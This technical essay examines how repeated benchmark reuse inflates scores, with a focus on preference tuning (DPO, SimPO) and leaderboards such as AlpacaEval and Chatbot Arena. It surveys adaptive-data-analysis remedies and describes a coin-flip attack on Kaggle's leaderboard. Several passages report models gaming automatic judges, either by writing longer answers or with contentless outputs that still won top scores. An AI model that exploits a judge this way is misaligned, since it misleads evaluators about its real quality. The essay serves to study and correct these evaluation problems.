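Suppose a team fixes k models before seeing any scores and tests them on n independent prompts, with each result between 0 and 1. With at least 95% probability, all k scores lie within

√( log(40k) / (2n) )

of the models' true scores. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent results is likely to stray, applied to every model on the list. On AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, the margin is 4.8 points for one model, 6.5 for 24 and 8.1 for 1,000. It grows slowly because k appears only inside a logarithm.

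This reasoning fails if the team chooses a model after seeing earlier scores, because the model then depends on the particular prompts in the test. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how bad this can get with an attack on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Participants submit predictions for a test set whose labels they can't see. Kaggle scores each submission on one part of the test set for a public leaderboard and keeps the rest for the final, private ranking. Someone who knows nothing about the task can climb the public leaderboard as follows:

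1. Submit k lists of coin-flip guesses for n yes-or-no labels.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each item, submit the majority answer among the kept lists.

A random list scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). The kept lists average about 0.4/√n more than 50%, which is 1.4 points when n = 805. On any one item, a kept list is therefore right about 51.4% of the time. That is a tiny advantage, but about k/2 lists vote, and the majority is right on a share of items close to

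Φ( 0.56 · √(k/n) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. While k is well below n, the excess over 50% grows like √(k/n). With 805 items:

| Random lists submitted | Score of the best list | Score of the majority vote | True accuracy of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 53% | 54% | 50% |
| 100 | 54% | 58% | 50% |
| 400 | 55% | 65% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 56% | 74% | 50% |

Picking the best list is ordinary selection, and the score gained by luck grows very slowly with the number of lists. The vote raises the score much faster because it uses every list's score. Blum and Hardt tried the attack on 12,000 simulated labels, 4,000 of them public. The standard leaderboard greatly overstated the final submission's accuracy, which remained at chance on the other 8,000 labels. Rounding the scores doesn't prevent this unless the rounding is coarser than about 1/√n for n public labels, which is 1.6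 percentage points here.

A team tuning DPO might adopt ten small changes to its recipe because each one raised the benchmark score slightly, and then test the combined recipe on the same prompts. If those gains were mostly noise, they could add up to an inflated score, much as they can with coin-flip submissions.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues produced the same effect with a procedure that resembles normal research. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, and split them equally into a training set and a holdout set. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set, although no classifier could beat 50% on new data.

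Their remedy, Thresholdout, is a program that stands between the analyst and the holdout set. For each model or attribute that the analyst wants to check, it works as follows:

1. It computes the average result on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two averages differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the training average.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average with random noise added and deducts one from a budget.
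4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

As long as the two sets agree, the analyst learns only that they agree, which is one bit of information. The noise also limits how much any answer can depend on a single holdout example. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer stays within a chosen tolerance of the truth until the budget runs out. The number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set if few of them overfit. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout removed the false 63% accuracy. When 20 attributes carried information about the label, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

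With the constants in the theorem, the guarantee requires about 55 million holdout examples for 100 queries, of which ten may overfit, at a tolerance of 5 points and 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their experiment and say that the theoretical values are not meant for direct use.

A preference-tuning team could adapt the idea by using one set of prompts freely and querying a second set only through Thresholdout, to check whether a win rate on the first set also holds on the second. With the experiment's threshold of 4 points, this check would catch severe overfitting but could not rank DPO variants that are 2 points apart.

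### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's own solution is simpler and needs no added noise. Their Ladder mechanism keeps a record of the best score so far. For each new submission:

1. It computes the score on the hidden test set.
2. If the score beats the record by more than a fixed step, it publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step, and updates the record.
3. Otherwise it publishes the old record again.

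With a step of 1 point, the record can rise only about 100 times, however many submissions there are, so its history contains little information about the test set. For k submissions and a test set of n examples, Blum and Hardt prove that the error of the published record is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), whereas the attack on the standard leaderboard produces an error on the order of √(k/n). They also prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k / n).

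The guarantee covers only the best score, and it is weak on small benchmarks. With 24 submissions and 805 prompts, the margin is more than 30 points even at the most favorable step size.

The step is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it automatically, at one standard error of the difference between the new submission's score and the current best score. If two language models received different win-or-loss verdicts on 30% of AlpacaEval's prompts, the step would be about 1.9 points. The automatic version resisted the attack in simulation. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition about photo quality, it produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's leaderboard.

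The drawback is that when a submission fails to set a record, participants learn nothing else about it. A team could not use the Ladder to see how win rate varies with β, because it would return the same number for every configuration below the record. The record also leaks some information. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that exploits this leak and proposes publishing an estimate from resampled data instead of the actual score. The Ladder also needs more test data when participants hold multiple accounts, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount grows in proportion to the number of accounts each participant holds. A group of AI agents that each query a benchmark separately would raise the same problem.

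### Why heavy reuse has done less damage than feared

Real benchmarks are reused far more than these guarantees can cover. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites the ARC Prize, a competition in abstract reasoning puzzles, which by 2024 had returned about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. Even for 10,000 models fixed in advance, the Hoeffding margin would be 25 points.

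Image classification provides a direct test of the damage from reuse, because researchers had used the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets for almost a decade. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019) collected new test images, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10.

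The order of the models suggests that those drops were not caused by severe overfitting. Models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones, as Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) point out in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. If adaptation to the old test set had caused the drops, newer models should have lost the most, because they had had more time to adapt. Instead, gains on the old images corresponded to even larger gains on the new ones. Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder.

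Models can keep the same ranking even when their scores drop a lot, because difficulty that affects every model equally doesn't change their order. In practice, some models' scores drop somewhat more than others', but two models switch places only if the difference between their drops is larger than the original gap between their scores.

Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, looked for the same problem in 120 Kaggle competitions covering many kinds of data and model. Participants had tested their work repeatedly against the public leaderboard, while the private data was used only for the final ranking. The researchers compared the public and private scores and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

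*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) plots several exceptions, competitions with large average gaps between public and private scores. But a gap alone doesn't prove overfitting, since one part of the test data may be harder. In the photo competition that Blum and Hardt studied, the leading submissions did slightly worse on the public part, the opposite of what overfitting would produce.

Mania and colleagues attribute part of this resilience to similarity between the models. They define the similarity of two models as the share of test images on which both are right or both are wrong. Across 66 ImageNet models, the average similarity was 0.85. Models with the same accuracies but independent errors would have averaged 0.62.

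Similar models tend to be lucky or unlucky together, so luck usually gives one a smaller lead over the other. If two models have nearly equal accuracy and similarity S, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about √((1 − S)/n). With 805 test items, the standard error is 2.2 points at a similarity of 0.62 and 1.4 points at 0.85.

The standard calculation allows researchers to test 257,397 models on ImageNet's 50,000 test images before the chance that any score is off by more than 1 point reaches 5%. Accounting for similarity between models raises the limit about fourfold. Under the stronger assumption that every model gets certain easy images right and that errors on the other images are independent, the limit is around 100 million. These figures apply to models fixed in advance.

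Tuning also produces similar models. Mania and colleagues trained 320 CIFAR-10 models with random settings, saved ten checkpoints of each, and found that the models agreed much more than chance would produce. They also examined an automated search that adapted its choices to earlier results. Twenty randomly picked configurations from that search had an average similarity of 97.5%, compared with the 93.8% that independent errors would give at the same accuracy. Even this difference raised the number of models that could be reliably tested on the same data about tenfold.

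Blum and Hardt suggest another explanation. Researchers who check only whether a new model clearly beats the previous best, and otherwise ignore its score, are in effect running the Ladder themselves. This may fit researchers who compare published models better than it fits an AI agent that reads every graded answer.

### Winner bias on language-model leaderboards

Language model benchmarks are much smaller than ImageNet. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate how much luck raised the top score on 14 of them. Their corrections range from 0.09 points on WildBench, which has 988 prompts, to 3.86 points on the instruction-following part of LiveBench, which has 50 prompts. Seven of the 14 corrections exceed 1 point.

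The method begins with a table that has one row per task and one column per model. The aim is to learn how far a winner's score typically exceeds its true value, so the full table plays the part of the truth and random samples from it play the part of the benchmark:

1. Draw m of the N rows at random, with replacement, keeping every model's result on each task together. Xu and colleagues set m to N^0.9, or 268 when N is 500.
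2. Rank the models on the drawn rows and note the winner.
3. Subtract that model's score on the full table from its score on the drawn rows.
4. Average this excess over 5,000 draws and multiply by √(m/N), because smaller samples are noisier than the real benchmark.

A standard bootstrap, which draws all N rows, underestimates the bias. The gaps between models in the table already include some luck, so if the draws are no noisier than the benchmark was, the observed leader keeps its lead too often. Drawing fewer rows makes near-equal models change places more often. In simulations with known true scores, the top score was 1.41 points too high on average. The correction with fewer rows reduced the error to 0.21 points, compared with 0.46 for the standard bootstrap.

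The February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software issues to fix, has 173 systems, with two tied for first at 79.2%. The estimated bias for first place is 1.12 points. Because of the tie, Xu and colleagues average the corrections for first and second place, which gives 0.90 points and an adjusted score of 78.3%. They place 13 systems in a leading group whose order they can't determine from the benchmark. During 2025 the top score rose 13 times, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

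AlpacaEval 2 is the benchmark most relevant to preference training. The correction lowers the highest raw win rate among its 208 models by about half a point, from 77.83% to 77.29%, and the leading group contains three models. To check the correction, Xu and colleagues chose a winner on half the prompts and scored it on the other half. The winner's score fell by 0.96 points on average, close to the bootstrap estimate of 0.85 for a benchmark of that size. Much smaller bootstrap draws raise the full-benchmark correction to 1.33 points. All of these figures are for the raw win rate, not the length-controlled one.

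Luck may account for more than half a point of a published DPO result. The bootstrap can correct for picking the best of the models in its table, but a leaderboard normally includes only the run that each team selected, so the correction misses the luck involved in choosing that run from a private sweep. A team that keeps its verdicts for every run and prompt can apply the same method to its own sweep.

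The correction can also be too large when the leader is well ahead. In a simulation with two models 10 points apart, the true bias was less than 0.01 points, but the correction averaged 0.18 points.

### Evaluating the whole tuning procedure

Even after correcting the winner's score, evaluators must decide what it should measure. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that once benchmark items have been used for tuning, evaluation should cover the full procedure, measuring the average performance on new tasks of the system deployed after tuning with a given budget. They tune prompts and small language-model programs rather than weights, but a DPO sweep followed by a choice of model has the same form.

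Their method, SIREN, takes over after tuning has ended. The tuner's shortlist of candidates is frozen, and the evaluation uses questions that the tuner never saw:

1. Split the evaluation questions at random into two halves.
2. Score every candidate on one half and turn the scores into weights, with higher scores receiving more weight.
3. Compute the weighted average of the candidates' scores on the other half.
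4. Repeat with new splits, ten in the experiments, and average the results.

The weights imply a rule that deploys each candidate with probability equal to its weight. Zhang and colleagues use weights instead of picking one winner because a small change in scores can switch the winner when candidates are close, which makes confidence intervals unreliable. They calculate the uncertainty by randomly reweighting the questions, without repeating the tuning.

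The test of SIREN used 11 open-weight models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark. Two tuning methods, random search and a prompt optimizer called DSPy, each ran with four budgets between 500,000 and 6.5 million tokens. The best candidate's score on the evaluation questions, which is what papers usually report, was 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference, depending on the subject and tuner. SIREN stayed within 0.2 points of the reference on average.

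This sometimes changed the decision to use a tuned prompt. With a budget of 1.5 million tokens, the best DSPy prompt for the Yi-1.5 model scored 21.4% in mathematics, compared with 19.6% for the default prompt. SIREN's estimate was 19.3%, which favors the default.

But much of that disagreement probably comes from the deployment rule. In these experiments, two candidates that score 35% and 25% receive weights of 52.5% and 47.5%, so SIREN nearly averages the whole shortlist. The reference uses the same rule. A team that deploys its best candidate should expect to beat its shortlist's average, even on new questions.

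Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps mix estimation error with differences between rules. One of their baselines helps to separate the two by picking a single winner on half the questions, scoring it on the other half, and averaging over ten splits. It scored only 0.7 to 0.9 points below the usual best score. This difference is a better estimate of how much luck raises the best score, though probably a slight overestimate, because half the questions identify the best candidate less reliably than all of them. For Yi-1.5, this baseline gave 21.1%, still above the default, so the tuned prompt may have been the right choice for a team that always deploys the winner.

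The same baseline would also work for a DPO sweep. If the team has stored its verdicts, it can repeatedly use half the prompts to choose a configuration and the other half to score it, without judging more responses.

### What carries over to preference tuning

The Hoeffding margin and the guarantees for Thresholdout and the Ladder hold for any type of model. They apply to raw win rates on independently drawn prompts, though not directly to length-controlled win rates, which come from a regression. But MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval have so few prompts that the guaranteed margins are wider than most of the differences teams want to measure.

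The reassuring results are harder to apply to preference training. Recht and colleagues studied only image classification. The Kaggle data are more varied, but those competitions also score submissions by a fixed rule. Mania and colleagues measured the similarity between models only for image classifiers and left open whether the same pattern holds for other tasks.

DPO runs that start from the same SFT model and use the same pairs may well be similar, but sampling and judging would hide some of that similarity. Two copies of an image classifier always give the same answers, but if a language model has a 70% chance of beating the baseline on a prompt, two samples from it receive the same verdict only 58% of the time. The protection that Mania and colleagues describe is therefore likely to be weaker for judged samples, and nobody seems to have measured it across a DPO sweep.

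When candidates are nearly equal, picking the top scorer inflates the reported score more than it hurts the choice of model. Xu and colleagues simulated two models with true scores of 50.0% and 50.5% on 500 tasks. The worse model won 43% of the time. On average, this lowered the true performance of the chosen model by only about 0.2 points, but the winning score was 1.2 points too high. A team comparing nearly equal configurations may therefore publish a gain that doesn't exist.

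### Luck and errors in the judge

Testing on new prompts reveals whether a model did well on the old ones by luck, but not whether the judge overrates it, for instance for writing longer answers. The same judge will overrate it on the new prompts too. Xu and colleagues' correction has the same limit because it treats the stored responses and verdicts as given, so it estimates only the luck that comes from which tasks the benchmark happened to include.

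In the 24-run example, the winner led the average run by 4.9 points, of which 1.8 were luck and 3.1 were a real gain in judged quality. Suppose that half the variance in judged quality reflects what human readers value and the other half reflects preferences peculiar to the judge, with no correlation between them. Selecting by the judge's score favors both equally, so each supplies half of the 3.1 points. A test on new prompts with the same judge would confirm all 3.1, but human readers would notice an improvement of only about 1.6 points.

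Adding prompts would reduce the effect of luck but not the effect of the judge's preferences. Selection would favor those preferences more strongly, because the scores would be less noisy.

Different second tests can separate these causes:

| Second test of the winner | Luck in sampled responses | Lucky match with the prompts | Errors peculiar to the first judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| New responses, same prompts, same judge | Exposed | Hidden | Hidden |
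| New responses, new prompts, same judge | Exposed | Exposed | Hidden |
| Same responses, human raters | Hidden | Hidden | Exposed |
| New responses, new prompts, human raters | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |

The Athanor agents' repeated evaluations belong in the first row. The test in the last row is the most informative and the most expensive, but it doesn't have to cover the whole sweep. Human raters can compare only the winner and the model the team would have released without any judged samples. With 400 comparisons, the standard error is about 2.5 points, which is small enough to confirm a large gain from tuning, but an improvement as small as the one in this example would be hard to detect.

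## Public leaderboards and automatic judges as shared feedback

Public leaderboards extend selection from a single team's sweep to a whole field. A leaderboard collects scores from many groups, and each group can read them before it chooses its next loss, dataset or learning rate. The same judge scores nearly all of the models, even though different people train them.

### Inherited settings

Most teams build on earlier work. When the training-data company Snorkel AI trained a chat model around the start of 2024, it took its prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset and its training recipe from Zephyr. Zephyr's developers had compared versions of their model by their scores on MT-Bench, which GPT-4 grades, so GPT-4's scores had probably influenced Snorkel's settings before the company trained anything.

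Datasets can carry feedback in the same way. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compares methods for deciding which pairs of responses a judge should label. For each method, the researchers build a dataset, train a model on it with DPO and score the model on four benchmarks. DPO on the original UltraFeedback pairs raises the AlpacaEval 2 score from 8.3% to 15.5%, which accounts for about half of the total improvement across the four benchmarks. Anyone who later downloads the best-scoring dataset will benefit from those evaluations, even if they train only one model.

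Researchers also build new losses from parts of old ones, and they are more likely to reuse a component that scored well. *RainbowPO* (2024), for example, combines improvements from earlier preference losses. Suppose researchers have tried 20 losses, five datasets and 24 configurations, and a newcomer adopts the winner of each comparison. The newcomer's choice is one of 20 × 5 × 24 = 2,400 possible combinations, so it carries up to 11.2 bits of feedback. The newcomer can still train one model, evaluate it once and truthfully report an evaluation budget of one.

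A new run with inherited settings has its own random seed and samples new responses, so some of the luck in the earlier score disappears. But an accidental match between the recipe and the benchmark's prompts or the judge's biases can carry over. Real improvements also carry over, which is why teams inherit settings.

No single paper contains enough information to count this inherited budget. The AlpacaEval 2 snapshot that Xu and colleagues analyzed for winner bias has 208 models, or about 167,000 judged responses, but that is a minimum because it leaves out the runs and losses that teams never published. Adding up the budgets of all the papers a team cites could count the same earlier sweep twice if two papers depend on it, and could miss the tuning behind default values in software libraries, which may have no citation.

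### Longer answers

If the judge has a consistent bias, all these teams receive the same misleading signal. The best-known example on AlpacaEval is a preference for long answers. Dubois and colleagues measured it by changing only a model's instructions. GPT-4 Turbo scored 50% against itself by default, 22.9% when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. AlpacaEval's developers had originally left length uncorrected because people showed a similar preference. Once the benchmark became a leaderboard, models began to exploit the preference in ways that human raters would probably not have rewarded.

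The length-controlled version fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(model's response wins) = σ( q + φ · tanh(ΔL / spread) + ψ · difficulty ).

Here q is the model's general strength relative to the baseline, and ΔL is the difference in length between the two responses. The tanh function flattens, so each additional paragraph matters less than the one before. The last term accounts for instructions on which the baseline is unusually strong or weak. Setting ΔL to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the corrected win rate.

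With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's scores ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, where people vote, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. But the corrected scores were still somewhat sensitive to length. Asking Claude 2.1 for more detail raised its corrected score from 25.3% to 30.3%. This 5-point gain is larger than the 3.5-point lead over DPO that Qu and colleagues report for their new loss. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that a DPO-trained Llama 3 model's corrected win rate varied between 23% and 29% depending on the length requested. Some of that variation may reflect quality, since a longer answer can contain more useful information.

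The length correction can also affect which training data look best. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compares DPO on preferences from GPT-4o with DPO on preferences based on the size of the model that wrote each response. The model trained on GPT-4o's preferences wrote answers about 200 characters longer and did poorly on AlpacaEval 2, probably because of the length correction. A team comparing the two datasets by raw win rate might have chosen differently.

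Newer judges seem less sensitive to length in some tests. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured a length bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges it tested on MT-Bench, though it cautions against generalizing beyond that setup. *Judging the Judges* (2026) paired answers with expanded versions of themselves and found that judges differed widely. Three of them, including a Llama model, favored the expanded answers, with bias scores of 0.24 to 0.44. Claude leaned toward the shorter answers (−0.12), and GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04). This test is more relevant to models that learn to pad their answers. A less biased judge helps only if the leaderboard adopts it, and AlpacaEval 2's standard scores come from GPT-4 Turbo.

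*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports that automatic judges have given top-ranked scores to outputs with no relevant content, even with length control.

### When a relative of the judge labeled the training data

A judge's preferences can also enter through the training labels. For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected about 64,000 prompts and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 then scored the 256,000 responses for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) describes how these scores become preference pairs, with the highest-scoring response overall as the chosen one and a random pick from the other three as the rejected one.

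AlpacaEval 2's judge, GPT-4 Turbo, is closely related to GPT-4, which supplied these labels. A model trained on UltraFeedback therefore learns from preferences similar to those that later determine its score. GPT-4 was also one of the 17 models in the response pool, so it should have answered about 24% of the prompts. The chosen responses may reflect GPT-4's style as well as its preferences.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured in *Preference Leakage* how strongly judges favor models trained on their own output. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash each answer 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and fine-tuned one copy of a Mistral model on each set of answers. Both teachers then judged the two copies against each other. The leakage score, which measures how far a copy's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average under both judges, as a share of that average, was 23.6%. In a symmetric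 case, each copy would win 61.8% of comparisons when its teacher is the judge and 38.2% when the other model is.

DPO produced a much smaller effect. In that experiment, the Mistral model first learned from human-written examples and then sampled two responses to each prompt. GPT-4o or Gemini picked the better one. The leakage score was 5.2%, equivalent to win rates of 52.6% and 47.4%. It was lower on AlpacaEval 2 (2.7%) than on Arena-Hard (7.7%).

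The effect was probably smaller partly because the teacher supplied only verdicts and no text. UltraFeedback contains both, so training on its pairs could leak more. But GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo are different models, which could reduce the leakage. In the fine-tuning experiments, using judges from the same series as the teachers, instead of the teachers themselves, reduced the score from 23.6% to 8.9%. Li, Sun and colleagues didn't test DPO on UltraFeedback's own pairs with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. An advantage of a point or two seems plausible, and many published loss functions differ by no more than that.

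Models trained on the same pairs with different losses all share this advantage, so much of it cancels when researchers rank the losses. It cancels less if one loss fits the labels more closely than another, and it doesn't cancel in a comparison with a model trained on human preferences. This advantage can arise from a single training run, whereas lucky selection requires more than one.

### Snorkel's model on AlpacaEval

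Snorkel's model is a well-documented case in which the judge of the training pairs and the judge of the benchmark had the same bias. The company started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and repeated the following steps three times:

1. Sample five responses from the current model to each of 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts.
2. Have PairRM, a small model trained to compare responses, rank the five.
3. Train the model with DPO, using the top response as the chosen one and the bottom response as the rejected one.

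This is iterated DPO. If each of the three rounds used 20,000 prompts, PairRM ranked 300,000 responses. Snorkel used no responses or labels from UltraFeedback. But LLM-Blender, the project behind PairRM, lists UltraFeedback among PairRM's training sets, so GPT-4's preferences could still have influenced Snorkel's model indirectly.

The trained model scored 30.2% on AlpacaEval 2 and ranked third. Best-of-16 sampling, with PairRM selecting the responses, raised the score to 34.9% and moved the entry to second place, behind GPT-4 Turbo. That increase should not be attributed to DPO.

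In *How Snorkel topped the AlpacaEval leaderboard (and why we’re not there anymore)* (2024), Snorkel explains that AlpacaEval and PairRM both favored longer responses, which encouraged its model to write them. Its best-of-16 responses were on average 28% longer than GPT-4 Turbo's. Snorkel asked the leaderboard's maintainers to adjust for length. The new scoring lowered Snorkel's result from 34.9% to 30.0% and raised the original GPT-4's from 23.6% to 38.1%, which put GPT-4 ahead.

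By April 2024 the entry had fallen to 12th place. Snorkel attributes most of the fall to the new scoring and the rest to newer models. The training still had some value, since the corrected score was slightly above that of Mistral Medium, a commercial model. But Snorkel doesn't report how many configurations it tried, so we can't separate the effect of DPO from that of selection.

Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2* cites Snorkel's model as an example of a wider pattern in which developers use methods such as DPO to raise AlpacaEval scores without a proportional gain in Chatbot Arena. Another example is a model from Contextual AI trained with KTO, an offline loss that learns from separate good and bad ratings instead of pairs. That model also lost eight places when AlpacaEval introduced length control.

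### Private testing in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena has no fixed list of prompts and uses human voters instead of an automatic judge, but companies can still select models by their scores there. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analyzed data on 2 million Arena comparisons and 243 models. They found that some companies tested several unreleased variants under anonymous names and could publish only the one they preferred. For January to March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. They found none from academic labs.

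To estimate the effect, they simulated variants whose scores varied around 1,200 and recorded the highest. The paper reports two inconsistent results, a gain of about 100 points from ten variants and a gain of about 50 points from 20. If the scores follow a bell curve, the first result requires a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27. The estimated gain therefore depends heavily on how much the variants are assumed to differ.

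The researchers also entered their own models. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena's operators object to both arguments. They call the spread in the simulation arbitrary and point out that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlap. They estimate that pre-release testing adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the effect fades to zero as new votes arrive.

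Part of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. The simulated gain is the whole rise in the best score, including any real differences between variants. LMArena counts only the part due to chance, which is why its figure shrinks as new votes come in. That figure is about the right size. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical variants would score about 14 points too high. The two copies' overlapping intervals are what identical models should produce, but a company that published only the higher score would still be reporting a result inflated by chance.

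Private testing also gives companies prompts to train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's supervised fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena replies that Arena-Hard uses an automatic judge, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect on human votes. These results concern leaderboards in general, because the experiment used no preference training and companies could have trained their private variants by any method.

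A dispute over Llama 4 led to new rules at LMArena. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that Meta entered an experimental version that ranked second, but users noticed that the public release lacked that version's expressive, emoji-filled style. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized to appeal to human voters.

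The site is now called Arena. The April 2026 version of its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows companies to test several variants and receive the results privately. If a company later releases one, its score stays marked as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A company that wants a score listed before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. A later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules.

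Singh and colleagues had proposed publishing every private score and limiting each company to, for example, three variants at a time. The policy includes neither measure.

### When iteration is useful learning

There is a good case for using leaderboards as feedback. LMArena argues that helping companies find their best models is a benefit, and according to The Decoder, it calls pre-release testing a legitimate way to identify the variant people prefer. If a benchmark tracks what people want, researchers learn something from each round of scores about which losses, data and settings work. The settings that later projects inherit then reflect accumulated knowledge, as in any branch of engineering.

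Length-controlled AlpacaEval has a correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena across 38 models of very different strength, but the correlation may be much lower in a DPO sweep, which compares close variants. Suppose scores across the leaderboard have a standard deviation of 12 points and a correlation of 0.98 with human preference. The part of the scores that human preference doesn't explain then has a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. If true quality within a sweep has a standard deviation of only 2 points, the same unexplained part would lower the correlation to about 0.64. Variants of one model probably share some of the judge's errors, so the real figure may be higher, but a team can't assume it is close to 0.98.

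Testing whether gains transfer would give more direct evidence. The easier test uses a second judge, preferably from a model family that supplied neither the training labels nor the scores used for selection. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), which introduces a length-control method for online training, does part of this by having another judge score the same stored responses. The method kept its lead over two competing ones. But agreement between judges is limited evidence, since PairRM and GPT-4 Turbo also agreed about Snorkel's long answers.

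Human votes are stronger evidence. Interconnects mentions that Starling Beta climbed ten places in Chatbot Arena after further preference training. Its answers became longer, but in a way that human raters found helpful. But it was trained with PPO, so it is an example of successful online training.

LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* offers a useful design for offline methods. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO using nine different reward models and collected 12,190 human votes on the results. Only the reward model varied, so differences in the human scores show which reward models led to improvements that people noticed.

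A similar experiment could test inherited recipes. Researchers would train one model with the original DPO settings and others with later recipes that raised AlpacaEval scores, all from the same starting model. Blinded raters would then compare each model's answers to new prompts with a common baseline's. If human win rates rose about as much as AlpacaEval's, the field would have learned something useful from the leaderboard. If they rose much less, most of the apparent progress would be specific to the judge. The raters should resemble the model's intended users, because the Llama 4 episode suggests a model can also be tuned to the tastes of one website's voters.

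## Offline methods compared under equal tuning

Researchers who compare offline losses have to tune each one separately, because each loss has its own settings and a value of β that suits one can ruin another's results. The comparison then depends on how widely they searched for each loss's settings. They can't quite hold everything else fixed, as LMArena's researchers could when they compared nine reward models.

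Researchers have proposed dozens of replacements for the DPO loss, usually with a table in which the new loss scores highest. SimPO is a good test of such claims because its paper reports a large gain and lists the settings searched, and several later studies retested it.

### SimPO's lead over DPO

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, changed the DPO loss in two ways. They dropped the reference model and scored each response by its average log-probability per token. They also required the chosen response to win by a target margin, γ. For a chosen response a and a rejected response b,

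loss = −log σ( β · (s(a) − s(b)) − γ ), where s(y) = log π(y) / (number of tokens in y).

*SimPO: Simple Preference Optimization with a Reference-Free Reward* tests its loss on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B against eight other losses, including R-DPO, which is DPO with a length penalty. The "Base" runs start from an SFT model trained on public data, and the "Instruct" runs start from a released chat model.

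| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2: DPO | AlpacaEval 2: R-DPO | AlpacaEval 2: SimPO | Arena-Hard: DPO | Arena-Hard: SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Base | 15.1 | 17.4 | 21.5 | 10.4 | 16.6 |
| Mistral Instruct | 26.8 | 27.3 | 32.1 | 16.3 | 21.0 |
| Llama 3 Base | 18.2 | 17.6 | 22.0 | 15.9 | 23.4 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 40.3 | 41.1 | 44.7 | 32.6 | 33.8 |

The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates. SimPO leads DPO everywhere, by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 on Arena-Hard.

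Meng and colleagues warn that earlier papers may have reported weak baselines because of too little tuning. They searched settings for every loss, using the same four learning rates throughout. They combined these with three values of β for DPO, giving 12 configurations, and with two values of β and six of γ for SimPO, giving 48.

A search four times as large gives SimPO an advantage, but probably a modest one. If two losses were equally good and their scores had a standard deviation of 2.5 points across configurations, as in the earlier 24-run example, the best of 48 runs would beat the best of 12 by about 1.5 points on average. SimPO also beat R-DPO, which had 48 configurations too, by 3.6 to 4.8 points on AlpacaEval 2.

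The range of the search probably mattered more than its size. The smallest β in the DPO grid was 0.01, but Meng and colleagues' plots for Mistral Base show AlpacaEval scores improving as β gets smaller, which suggests that the best value was below 0.01. Gorbatovski and colleagues later tried smaller values and got their best DPO results at 0.003 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.005 with Mistral 7B.

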